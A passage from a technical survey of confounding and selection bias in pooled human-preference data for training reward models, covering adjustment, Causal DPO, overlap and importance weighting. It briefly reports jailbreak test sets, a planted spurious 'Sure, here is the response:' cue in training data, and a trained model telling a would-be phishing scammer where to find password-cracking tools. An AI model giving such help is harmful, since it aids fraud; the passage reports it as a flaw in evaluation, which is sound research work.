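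The distortion is worse when some responses are compared much more often than others. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe a population in which most comparisons involve one popular response, so training fits those comparisons well but misorders two rarely compared responses. A language model that can only move probability between those two then favors the worse one. Gölz and colleagues measure distortion as the ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction users get, and prove that this ratio has no upper limit when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They add that Chatbot Arena's rankings are sensitive in the same way, since the site shows new and highly ranked models more often. The example and the proof describe worst cases, and nobody has measured how close a real pooled dataset comes to them.

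### Raters linked to what enters the pool

A different graph applies when the type of rater affects both entry and choice:

$$T \rightarrow L \leftarrow C \rightarrow S$$

This is the original example of experts and lay people. If experts make up a share $q$ of the pool and $q^*$ of the target population, and prefer the detailed answer with probability $p_e$ where lay people do so with probability $p_l$, the error in the preference share is

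$$(q - q^*)(p_e - p_l) = (0.6 - 0.2)(0.8 - 0.4) = 0.16,$$

which is the difference between 64% and 48%. The error vanishes if the pool has the right mix or if the groups agree. A more flexible model of the text does nothing about either factor, because within the pool 64% is the correct answer.

When people write the prompts they judge, the rater's type also affects the text:

$$C \rightarrow T \rightarrow L, \qquad C \rightarrow L$$

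Suppose experts write 90% of the niche medical questions in a pool and 10% of the everyday ones, and lay people write the rest. Experts still prefer the detailed answer 80% of the time on both kinds of question, and lay people 40%. The detailed answer then wins 76% of the time on niche questions and 44% on everyday ones. A reward model trained on this data will score the detailed answer 1.15 higher than the other answer on niche questions and 0.24 lower on everyday ones, even though each person's taste is the same for both.

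Whether that is an error depends on who will read the answers. If experts still ask nine out of ten niche questions after the model's release, 76% is the right figure for those readers and needs no correction. It becomes wrong when the mix of people asking each kind of question changes, for example because patients start pasting in their own pathology reports. If experts make up 20% of the target population for every question, the gap should be −0.08 on both kinds of question.

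Assigning prompts at random removes the arrow from $C$ to $T$, but not the one from $C$ to $L$, and it does not affect who volunteers to rate. Alternatively, one can record $C$ and apply the assumptions within each type of rater. Unconfoundedness then only has to hold separately among experts and among lay people, but positivity becomes harder to satisfy, because each group must have a chance of seeing every relevant kind of text. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments, accuracy falls as the overlap between the kinds of text the groups see shrinks.

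HH-RLHF is a real example, with the rater's instructions as $C$. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on its helpful collection, one on its harmless collection and one on both. They tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one. The helpful-only model scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmless-only model for 3.7%, and the merged model for 25.1%. On ordinary requests, the merged model matched people's judgments of helpfulness 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpful-only model. Merging thus produced a compromise that matched neither set of instructions. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the different instructions from that of the different prompts, since the two collections differ in both.

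The same researchers also tried to detect hidden context without using the collection labels. They trained models that output a range of possible rewards for each response, and calculated what fraction of the variation in reward the text explains. With one version of the method, the fraction was 0.89 on the helpful data, 0.77 on the harmless data and 0.53 on the two combined. A drop like that is a sign that something unrecorded affects the preference labels, but it isn't enough to identify the missing factor or to tell whether the pool has too much of it.

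### Selection on the result

Sometimes the verdict itself affects whether a comparison survives:

$$T \rightarrow L \rightarrow S, \qquad T \rightarrow S$$

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$. The pool records a win for A with probability $s_A$ and a win for B with probability $s_B$, and $k = s_A/s_B$. Among recorded comparisons, the odds that A won are

$$\frac{p\,s_A}{(1-p)\,s_B} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

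Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\text{recorded gap} = \text{true gap} + \ln k.$$

In the target population of the running example, 48% prefer the detailed answer and the gap is −0.08. If wins for that answer are twice as likely to enter the pool ($k = 2$), the recorded gap is $-0.08 + 0.69 = +0.61$, and the detailed answer appears to win 65% of the time. Any $k$ above $0.52/0.48 \approx 1.08$ flips the sign. The overall recording rate doesn't affect the bias. A site that loses nine out of ten verdicts at random has $k = 1$ and no bias, but even a very small loss can cause serious bias if it falls mostly on one side. A developer who can put an upper bound on $k$ can also bound the error.

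This kind of selection is hard to notice because the Bradley-Terry model can still fit the data perfectly. Suppose a comparison between an answer with bullet points and one without is $k$ times as likely to enter the pool when the bulleted answer wins as when it loses, and comparisons between two answers of the same kind are unaffected. Then every recorded probability matches a reward equal to the true one plus $\ln k$ for bullet points. A test on held-out comparisons from the same pool would not reveal the error, because they were selected in the same way.

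Curators introduce such selection when they filter by label. If they drop nine out of ten labels that disagree with an existing reward model, $k = 10$ in favour of whichever response that model scored higher, and every gap moves 2.3 points toward that response. UltraMix's curators dropped all such labels, which makes $k$ infinite. Some of those labels were surely mistakes, but the formula covers only the loss of genuine verdicts. A filter that mostly removes errors may still improve the data.

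Selection also affects Stanford Human Preferences. The dataset includes only pairs in which the later comment had the higher score, so the later comment always wins. The reward model isn't given posting times, but if later comments also tend to be longer or to correct earlier ones, it will learn to reward those features partly because of the selection rule.

According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), the policy that minimises the DPO loss puts more probability on responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. Removing verdicts on one side changes those relative frequencies.

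### Averaging before or after the log-odds

Even if a developer has avoided or corrected all of these problems and knows how every group in the target population would choose, there are two ways to compute a single reward gap. Averaging the groups' choice probabilities and then taking the log-odds gave −0.08 in the running example, while averaging the groups' log-odds gave −0.05. The results differ because the log-odds function is curved.

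The difference is negligible here, but it can be large when a minority feels strongly. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) considers a population in which 70% of people have a reward gap of +1 in favour of an option and the rest have a large negative gap. If the minority's gap is −10, the option still wins 51% of choices, because the minority can at most reject it every time. The fitted gap is then about +0.05, while the average of individual gaps is −2.3.

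Aouad and colleagues also show that when the differences between responses' features follow a normal distribution, standard training on many pairs recovers the direction of a weighted average of people's rewards. Each person's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the comparisons, where $p$ is their probability of choosing the first response. People with the firmest preferences therefore get the least weight, since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for someone who is undecided and about 0.01 for someone who picks one side 99% of the time.

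This is not always a defect. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The −0.05 can also change while the recorded choices stay the same, because a group's average log-odds depend on how much its members agree. If half of the experts prefer the detailed answer 99% of the time and half 61%, the group still prefers it 80% of the time, but the average of their two gaps is +2.52, and the population average becomes +0.18. The −0.08 stays the same however finely one divides the raters.

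In some populations the choice makes little difference. Aouad and colleagues prove that if individual rewards vary symmetrically around their mean, the option chosen more often in a pair also has the higher average reward. They therefore replace the usual loss with one that only rewards predicting which option the majority prefers. On personas simulated by language models, their method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. However, the symmetry is an assumption about people, and the Pell Grant example violates it because a few students need information that most would rather skip.

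Without such an assumption, anonymous single comparisons cannot determine the average reward gap between two options. If everyone is indifferent, an option wins half of its comparisons and the average gap is 0. If 10% of people favour it by 4 and the other 90% disfavour it by 0.215, the average gap is +0.21, but the option still wins half of its comparisons, so the records would look identical. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with two raters and two responses, any method can miss the average reward by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) contains a related proof that methods which minimise an average loss over such comparisons cannot in general recover how widely individual gaps vary.

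A developer who wants the average of individual rewards therefore needs more information than a single choice from each anonymous person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences under mild conditions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) derives a consistent estimate of the average from how long each person took to decide, given a particular model of the decision process over time. The first method needs an identifier that links each person's choices, and the second needs the time each choice took, but either can easily be lost when datasets are pooled.

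## Adjusting for recorded differences between sources

Some pools include records of who rated each comparison or what instructions the raters followed. A developer can then estimate each group's preferences and weight the estimates by the group's share of the target population. Statisticians call this back-door adjustment. The available experiments use single datasets with known parts or simulated selection, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave the case of many merged datasets to future work.

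### Within groups first, then across them

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines a back-door path as any path in a causal graph that begins with an arrow into the treatment. When people write the prompts they judge, the rater's type $C$ creates such a path between the text $T$ and the label $L$, $T \leftarrow C \rightarrow L$. Among raters of one type, $C$ doesn't vary, so it cannot link $T$ and $L$.

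For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$, the adjusted preference is

$$P^*(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \succ y' \mid x, c)\,P^*(c),$$

where $P(y \succ y' \mid x, c)$ is the share of type-$c$ raters who prefer $y$ and $P^*(c)$ is the share of type $c$ in the target population.

In the earlier example, experts wrote 90% of the niche questions. Of 1,000 comparisons on these questions, 900 come from experts, who prefer the detailed answer in 720, and 100 come from lay people, who prefer it in 40. The raw share preferring the detailed answer is 76%, a gap of +1.15. For a population that is 20% expert, the adjusted share is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 48\%$, a gap of −0.08. The everyday questions give the same result.

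The correction makes the estimate less precise. Lay people make up 80% of the target population but supplied only 100 of these 1,000 comparisons, so the standard error of the adjusted share is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the raw share. The sample is large enough to show that 76% is far too high, but not to tell whether the true gap is positive or negative.

The textbook formula uses the mix of groups in the data instead of $P^*(c)$. If niche and everyday questions are equally common in the pool, half of the raters are experts, and the formula gives 60% on both kinds of question. This removes the confounding, but the resulting gap of +0.41 is wrong for a population that is only 20% expert.

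A developer also has to decide which variables to adjust for. Le and colleagues choose confounders from knowledge of how people collected the data, and exclude any variable that comes after the treatment. This excludes whether a pair survived a filter based on its label, since adjusting for that could create new bias. The name of the source is a more reasonable candidate, but it combines differences in raters, instructions and response models. Using it also requires a value of $P^*(c)$ for each source, and it is hard to know what share of the public a Reddit community should represent.

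If nobody recorded the groups, a developer might try to infer them. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, does so with soft clustering, which gives each record a degree of membership in several groups. With preference data, the clusters might reflect topics instead of types of rater, and adjusting for them would not fix the original problem.

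### What Causal DPO computes

Le and colleagues apply back-door adjustment to DPO. Their confounder $u$ is the instruction (helpful or harmless) in HH-RLHF and the Reddit community in SHP. Their method, Causal DPO, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of comparisons, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.
2. Draw $K$ values of the confounder. For HH-RLHF these are both instructions, and for SHP they are 4 of the 18 communities.
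3. Insert each value $u_k$ into the prompt as text, and compute the probability of both responses under the model in training, $\pi$, and the fixed starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
4. Update $\pi$ to lower the loss

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,u_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,u_k)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,u_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,u_k)}\right).$$

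For any single $u_k$, this is the ordinary DPO loss with a tag added to the prompt. Averaging over $k$ is meant to make the adjustment. The exact loss has that average inside the logarithm, and Le and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that their loss is an upper bound on it.

A more basic problem is that back-door adjustment requires each group's preferences, which a model can learn only if training matches each comparison with the group it came from. The published algorithm instead attaches every sampled tag to every comparison without changing the comparison's recorded label.

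With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, Causal DPO as written learns the same preferences as ordinary DPO. For the original pool of 600 expert and 400 lay comparisons, a real adjustment would tag each comparison with its own rater's type, estimate that 80% of experts and 40% of lay people prefer the detailed answer, and average these to 48%. Causal DPO would instead train on all 1,000 comparisons twice, once with the tag "expert" and once with the tag "lay person". The detailed answer wins 640 times under each tag, so the fitted gap is +0.58 under both, as is their average. Moving the average inside the logarithm would not help, because training would then match the average to the same 64%.

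Causal DPO nevertheless scored better in most of the tests. Le and colleagues trained three small language models on each dataset and measured reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher implied reward. On SHP, Qwen2.5-3B reached an accuracy of 0.6445 with Causal DPO and 0.5859 with DPO. Causal DPO also beat DPO in the other five combinations of model and dataset, by 0.8 to 5.9 percentage points.

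Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, so the test sets probably had 256 pairs. In that case, the SHP result is 165 correct answers against 150, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Six wins out of six still suggest that something helped. Showing the model each comparison several times with slightly different prompts may make training more effective. The ablation fits this explanation, since sampling two, four or six communities gave nearly the same accuracy, between 0.63 and 0.64. A run with meaningless tags would be a good way to test this.

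### Why held-out pairs are a poor test

Even if Causal DPO did use each comparison's own group, higher accuracy on held-out SHP pairs would not show that it had removed confounding, because those pairs were selected in the same way as the training pairs. In the niche medical questions above, the uncorrected reward prefers the detailed answer and agrees with 76% of held-out labels. The corrected reward prefers the short answer and would agree with 52% of choices in the target population, but it agrees with only 24% of held-out labels, so testing on held-out data from the pool would lead to rejecting the right correction.

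Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a more general result about corrections that reduce a reward model's reliance on one feature, such as length. They construct four cases in which the test data, the true reward, the learned reward and the correction are identical, and only the language model at the start of training differs. The correction works in one case, but in the others it shifts the trained model towards another unwanted feature, lowers the true reward, or both. Every score computed on the test data is the same in all four cases, including scores that use the true reward of each response.

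The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, but Lamparth and colleagues produced an example. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model and a penalty on length. The average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model expressed more confidence in its answers. To catch such effects, they recommend examining the trained model's own responses and tracking several features at once.

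Le and colleagues used a larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to compare each of their models' responses with the chosen response in the dataset. For the 3B model on SHP, Causal DPO won 55.5% of these comparisons and DPO won 55.0%. On HH-RLHF, Causal DPO won 57.5%, behind DPO at 58.2% and β-DPO, a variant that adjusts $\beta$ during training, at 59.9%. These results depend heavily on which model is the judge. When OpenChat-3.5 judged the 3B models on HH-RLHF, Causal DPO narrowly came first. When Mistral-7B judged them on SHP, Causal DPO's lead over DPO was 14 percentage points instead of 0.5.

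Another limitation of the HH-RLHF win rates is that the judge is instructed only to pick the "more helpful" response, even when the prompt comes from the harmless collection. In one published example, a user planning a phishing scam asks whether a password-cracking program is easy to use. Causal DPO's model replies that it is and that the user can find one on the internet, and the judge counts this reply as a win.

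### Whose average the uniform weights describe

Le and colleagues give each of the confounder's $|U|$ values the same weight, $1/|U|$. This amounts to choosing a target population, which for SHP is one where all 18 communities are the same size.

The average is harder to interpret on HH-RLHF because the two groups received different instructions. With equal weights, it would reflect how people judge responses to a request for hacking advice when half are told to reward helpfulness and half to reward safety.

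A developer who wants the model to refuse such requests needs the judgments people made under the safety instruction, and should keep the instruction as an input to the reward model instead of averaging over it.

### Subtracting the confounder from a score

Adjustment can also work on a numerical outcome, such as votes or clicks. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) studies this case, starting with an experiment on the question-and-answer site Academia Stack Exchange. Answers and questions posted on Mondays both get higher scores there, and views follow the same weekly pattern, so the cause is probably traffic rather than better writing.

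Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to every answer posted on a Monday and paired answers to the same question, treating the higher-scoring one as preferred. A model trained only to imitate the answers wrote "Happy" in 13.7% of its responses, close to the one in seven days that are Mondays. After DPO on the pairs, the figure was 21.2%.

The imbalance behind this increase was small. Among pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, which gives log-odds of $\ln(958/887) \approx 0.077$. Loghmani trained with $\beta = 0.1$, so the exact solution from the first section multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{0.077/0.1} \approx 2.2$. That would raise 13.7% to about 26%, a little above the measured figure. An imbalance this small could be partly due to chance, but training still amplifies it.

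A second experiment tests how useful such records are. The news site Upworthy ran thousands of randomised tests of alternative headlines. Loghmani trained one model on pairs of headlines from these tests and another on the click rates of single headlines, keeping only one headline from each test to imitate an ordinary company's logs. On held-out randomised tests, the first model had an AUROC of 0.82 and the second 0.74. The second model was also trained on far fewer headlines, so confounding may explain only part of the difference.

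The Upworthy results confirm that held-out data from the same logs as the training data can be a poor guide to choosing regularisation strength. Click rates varied from month to month, and stronger regularisation, which keeps a model's weights small, made the model less likely to learn this variation. The best strength was 18,000 when measured on validation data from the same logs, but 50,000 when measured on the randomised tests.

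Loghmani's correction, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the outcome is a sum,

$$\text{outcome} = g(\text{text, other features}) + h(\text{confounder}) + \text{noise}.$$

Loghmani's method estimates $h$, subtracts it from each recorded outcome, and trains the reward model on what remains. It estimates $h$ using an instrumental variable, which shifts the confounder and affects the outcome only through that shift.

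The evidence for this correction comes from a simulation. Loghmani gave real sports headlines an artificial engagement score equal to their sentiment plus 0.1 times the team's popularity, plus noise. The aim was to learn to write positive headlines. In the harder of two versions, the team's popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, so headlines about popular teams tended to be more negative. The total effect of sentiment on the score was $1 - 0.1 \times 10.5 = -0.05$, so the raw scores hid the benefit of positive headlines.

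In that version, a model trained on the raw scores wrote headlines with an average sentiment of 0.493, hardly better than the 0.476 of a model trained only to imitate existing headlines. DeconfoundLM reached 0.850. Recording a confounder and showing it to the model is not always enough. Putting popularity into the prompt text, as Causal DPO does with its confounder, had worked well in the easier version, where popularity did not depend on sentiment, but here the headlines averaged only 0.494.

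Subtracting $h$ has limited use in pairwise data. If one person compares two responses in one sitting, $h$ is the same for both and cancels out of the reward gap. Subtraction matters when the two responses gathered their votes under different conditions, as on Stack Exchange or in SHP. It also can't represent the difference between experts and lay people, because expertise changes how much a person likes detail rather than just adding a constant to every score. Loghmani acknowledges that the additive form is a limitation.

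### When some combinations never occur

Every form of adjustment depends on overlap, which is the positivity assumption applied within each type of rater. Even when some overlap exists, there can be too little to be useful. For example, complete answers are seldom short, so few comparisons show whether people value completeness or length.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, whose responses are scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for instruction following, to measure the effect of thin overlap. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score and used it to label pairs of responses. Then they selected training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the differences in the two scores had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They trained the reward model on the texts and labels without the scores. The labels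 and the selection are therefore artificial, although the texts are real.

They tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation, and on shifted pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The second column of the table comes from their formula for normally distributed differences, $\frac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

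| Correlation in training | Training pairs where the two qualities conflict | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Only pairs in which the qualities conflict show how much each one counts, and these become rare as the correlation rises. Accuracy on the shifted pairs falls by 6.7 percentage points from the first row to the last, while accuracy on familiar pairs falls by only 1.7. The shifted pairs are harder even with no correlation, so the 10-point difference in the last row is not all due to poor overlap. Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation between the two scores is 0.63, close to the third row.

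This experiment has no confounder, and enough data would eventually fix the problem. The second experiment adds a confounder. It uses Siththaranjan and colleagues' extended version of HH-RLHF, which has synthetic labels so that every pair is labeled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Each training example includes the rater's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the objective matched the prompt's original collection. At 50% the two are unrelated, and at 100% the data are like the original HH-RLHF, where only raters told to reward safety see the harmful requests.

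One study compared three reward models built on the same text embeddings. The base model takes the rater's objective as an extra input. The two-headed model converts the text into a shared representation and has a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network that discourages the representation from carrying information about the objective. The study tested all three on predicting labels for mismatched examples, such as how a rater focused on helpfulness would judge responses to a harmful request.

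| Training prompts that match the objective | Base, mismatched | Two heads, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

With no overlap, all three models do only slightly better than chance on mismatched examples, and the adversarial model does worst. It does best on matched examples, however, so a developer with only the original kind of data would have picked it. The adversarial model helps when there is some overlap, and even a little makes a large difference. When 10% of the training examples, or about 3,000 comparisons, are mismatched, its accuracy on such examples rises from 53.5% to 58.9%.

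Le and colleagues used the original HH-RLHF, which corresponds to the bottom row. Their theorem assumes that they have recorded every confounder, but it doesn't mention overlap. Suppose that, under the safety instruction, 90% of people prefer a refusal to an answer that explains how to hack a phone. Nobody judged this prompt under the helpfulness instruction, so the share $q$ who would prefer the refusal there could be anything from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the adjusted share is

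$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5\,q,$$

which lies between 45% and 95%. The reward gap could be anywhere from −0.20 to +2.94, and even its sign is unknown. Because Causal DPO reuses the recorded label under both tags, it in effect sets $q$ to 0.9. That assumes people told to reward helpfulness would judge the hacking request exactly as people told to reward safety did.

### Balanced and factored representations

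The adversarial model is an example of balancing, which tries to make groups comparable by changing how the model represents their texts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's version, the extra network tries to guess the rater's objective from the shared representation. Training updates that network to guess better, but reverses the sign of its gradient before passing it back to the shared layers, so those layers change in the direction that makes guessing harder. The overall objective is

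$$\min_{\text{reward model}}\ \max_{\text{guesser}}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guess}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the balancing. If harmful and ordinary prompts end up with similar representations, what an output learned from one kind can carry over to the other.

But a reward model for safety has to detect whether a request is harmful. When prompt type determines the objective, any feature that identifies a harmful request also identifies the objective, so perfect balancing would remove it. The model could then no longer tell a refusal to explain hacking from a refusal to write a poem. In the experiment, accuracy on matched examples did not fall, so such features were at most partly removed, but a stronger penalty could do more damage.

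Other methods balance a named feature of the response. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) penalises statistical dependence between the reward and a feature such as length. In its experiments, a stronger penalty reduced the reward models' preference for long responses, and the resulting language models did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

Making the reward independent of a feature is the wrong goal if the feature is correlated with something people want. Suppose half of all responses are complete and people care only about completeness, which is worth 1 point. If 80% of complete responses are long and 80% of incomplete ones are short, the correct reward averages 0.8 for long responses and 0.2 for short ones. A reward with equal averages must overrate some short responses or underrate some long ones.

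Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that two methods of removing length from the reward lowered accuracy and more than doubled the errors on prompts where people want longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that removes the overall trend of reward with length. On one set of prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before.

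Factored representations are meant to separate useful features from irrelevant ones without anyone having to specify either. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split the representation of each response into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part feeds the reward, and a penalty limits how much information it holds. A second network is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and the same gradient reversal pushes anything that helps the prediction out of that part. A decoder must rebuild the original representation from both parts together, so that training cannot just discard information.

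Yang and colleagues trained this model on HH-RLHF. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was 72.3%, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. Across four other datasets, its accuracy averaged 62.3%, compared with 59.7% for the standard model. It did no better than the standard model on SHP, one of those four (53.9% against 54.2%).

They also planted a false clue by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. On HH-RLHF test data where the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected responses, the planted clue lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and the factored model's by only 1.7. This suggests the factored model may help with pools that contain stray markers like the one in Skywork's data.

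Still, the word "causal" is too strong for what the training can do. Both networks learn from the same recorded labels, so they cannot distinguish a feature that people care about from one that predicts those labels only because of selection. In the pool of experts and lay people, detail does predict the recorded choices, and nothing in the method would lower the gap from +0.58 to −0.08.

### Dropping what does not overlap

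A developer can avoid guessing by discarding the parts of the pool where only one group gave its opinion. *Moving the Goalposts*, a 2006 working paper on treatment effects by Crump and colleagues, discusses this approach. The remaining data can support a sound estimate, but for a narrower target population.

Suppose experts and lay people both ask everyday medical questions, but only experts ask about pathology reports. On everyday questions the adjusted gap is −0.08, as before. On pathology questions, 90% of experts prefer the detailed answer, and lay people's preferences are unknown, so the developer drops those questions. After release, patients start pasting in their own reports, and 70% of lay people turn out to prefer the detailed answer too. The correct share is then $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 74\%$, a gap of +1.05.

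The estimate of −0.08 was right, but only for everyday questions. A reward model can score any text, and one trained only on those questions may well carry the slight preference for short answers over to pathology reports. The developer therefore has to state which prompts the correction covers and keep the reward model from scoring other prompts unchecked. For HH-RLHF, the correction would cover at most the borderline prompts that could plausibly have come from either collection. It would exclude the clearly harmful requests, where the two instructions conflict most.

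## Weighting comparisons by their chance of inclusion

Weighting, unlike back-door adjustment, does not need an estimate of what each group prefers. The developer trains a single reward model on all the comparisons and weights each one in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the pool, so that under-represented comparisons count for more. Most experiments on weighting use simulated labels, randomly assigned texts or images. One study reweighted a real preference pool but derived the weights from benchmark results instead of estimating each comparison's chance of inclusion.

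### The weighted loss

Let $q(z)$ be the frequency of a comparison $z$ in the target population, where $z$ covers the prompt, the two responses and the type of rater. Let $e(z)$ be its propensity, here the probability that it enters the pool, and let $\bar e$ be the average propensity. The comparison then has frequency $p(z) = q(z)\,e(z)/\bar e$ in the pool. If the developer divides each Bradley-Terry loss $\ell(z)$ by the propensity, the average over the pool is

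$$E_{\text{pool}}\left[\frac{\ell(z)}{e(z)}\right] = \sum_z \frac{q(z)\,e(z)}{\bar e}\cdot\frac{\ell(z)}{e(z)} = \frac{1}{\bar e}\,E_{\text{target}}[\ell(z)].$$

The propensities cancel, leaving the target population's average loss times a constant. Training therefore minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i \omega_i\,\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)\big]}{\sum_i \omega_i}, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{q(z_i)}{p(z_i)} = \frac{\bar e}{e(z_i)}.$$

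Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. Machine learning researchers usually work with the ratio $q/p$ directly and call it importance weighting. *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (2024) applies the same correction to recommender systems, where the propensity is the chance that a user's rating of a topic appears in the data.

In the original pool of experts and lay people, experts are 60% of the raters but 20% of the target population, so each expert comparison gets a weight of $0.2/0.6 = 1/3$. Each lay comparison gets $0.8/0.4 = 2$. The 480 expert choices of the detailed answer count as 160, and the 160 lay choices count as 320. The detailed answer therefore gets 480 of the total weight of 1,000, or 48%, which gives a reward gap of −0.08, the same as with adjustment.

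Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{600\times\frac19 + 400\times 4} = 600.$$

The standard error of the share rises from about 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

In practice, the procedure has five steps:

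1. Name the target population and find out its makeup, for example from user records or a sample of its prompts.
2. Estimate each comparison's chance of entering the pool, or the ratio $q/p$.
3. Weight each comparison's loss by the inverse of that chance, or by the ratio.
4. Cap the largest weights if a few comparisons dominate, and divide by the sum of the weights.
5. Check that the weighted pool matches the target population.

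The last step is easy to do too coarsely. In the pool where experts wrote 90% of the niche questions and 10% of the everyday ones, with equal numbers of each, half of the raters are experts. Weights based on that overall figure are 0.4 for experts and 1.6 for lay people, and they make the weighted pool exactly 20% expert, as it should be. But experts still carry 69% of the weight on niche questions and 3% on everyday ones, so the detailed answer wins 68% of the time on niche questions and 41% on everyday ones, when both figures should be 48%. Both the weights and the check have to be worked out for each combination of rater and question type.

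Weighting can correct even for selection that depends on the verdict, provided the selection rate is known. If a curator randomly dropped nine out of ten labels that disagreed with a reward model, and recorded that rate, each remaining one could be given a weight of 10. If the curator dropped all such labels, as UltraMix's curators did, their chance of inclusion is zero and no weighting can correct for their absence.

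### Weights for prompts

Developers can count experts, but nearly every prompt is unique, so they cannot count how often each one occurs. A classifier can estimate the ratio instead. The developer collects $n_q$ prompts from the target population and $n_p$ from the pool, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. If $d(x)$ is the correct probability that prompt $x$ came from the target sample, then

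$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{n_p}{n_q}\cdot\frac{d(x)}{1-d(x)}.$$

With equal-sized samples of pooled and target prompts, a pooled prompt with an estimated 0.8 probability of coming from the target sample gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The target prompts don't need preference labels, so a log of real user requests is enough.

In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead use this identity to estimate how much likelier a response is among the chosen ones than among the rejected ones. For some of their 8-billion-parameter language models, a 1-billion-parameter classifier was enough. They point out that accuracy on held-out data makes it simple to choose between classifiers. Weighting, however, requires the probabilities to be right. Outputting 0.995 where 0.99 is correct barely changes a classifier's accuracy, but it raises the weight from 99 to 199.

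A classifier can also be too good at telling the samples apart. If the target prompts come from a phone app and contain more typing errors, the classifier will give misspelled prompts large weights, even if spelling has no effect on which answer people prefer. This wastes data without removing any bias. It is often safer to weight by a few broad categories that plausibly affect preferences, such as topic and language.

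Such weights can leave most of the effective sample size intact. To bring the share of information-seeking prompts in UltraMix from 28.5% back up to TuluDPO's 48.6%, a developer would give those pairs a weight of 1.71 and all others 0.72. The effective sample size would still be 83% of the actual one.

### Weights for responses

Weighting the texts is worthwhile only when no Bradley-Terry reward can fit everyone's choices. The best fit then depends on the distribution of responses in the data, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves. A developer may want that distribution to match the responses the reward model will score in use, such as those of a particular language model $\pi_T$.

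In a pool, the propensity of a pair of responses is a mixture over all the models that could have written it. If models $m$ and $m'$ wrote a share $a_{mm'}(x)$ of the pairs for prompt $x$, then

$$\mu(y,y'\mid x) = \sum_{m,m'} a_{mm'}(x)\,\pi_m(y\mid x)\,\pi_{m'}(y'\mid x), \qquad \omega = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)\,\pi_T(y'\mid x)}{\mu(y,y'\mid x)}.$$

The probability of the label cancels out of the weight as long as people in the pool and the target population would judge the same texts alike. Otherwise, the weight needs another factor for the rater.

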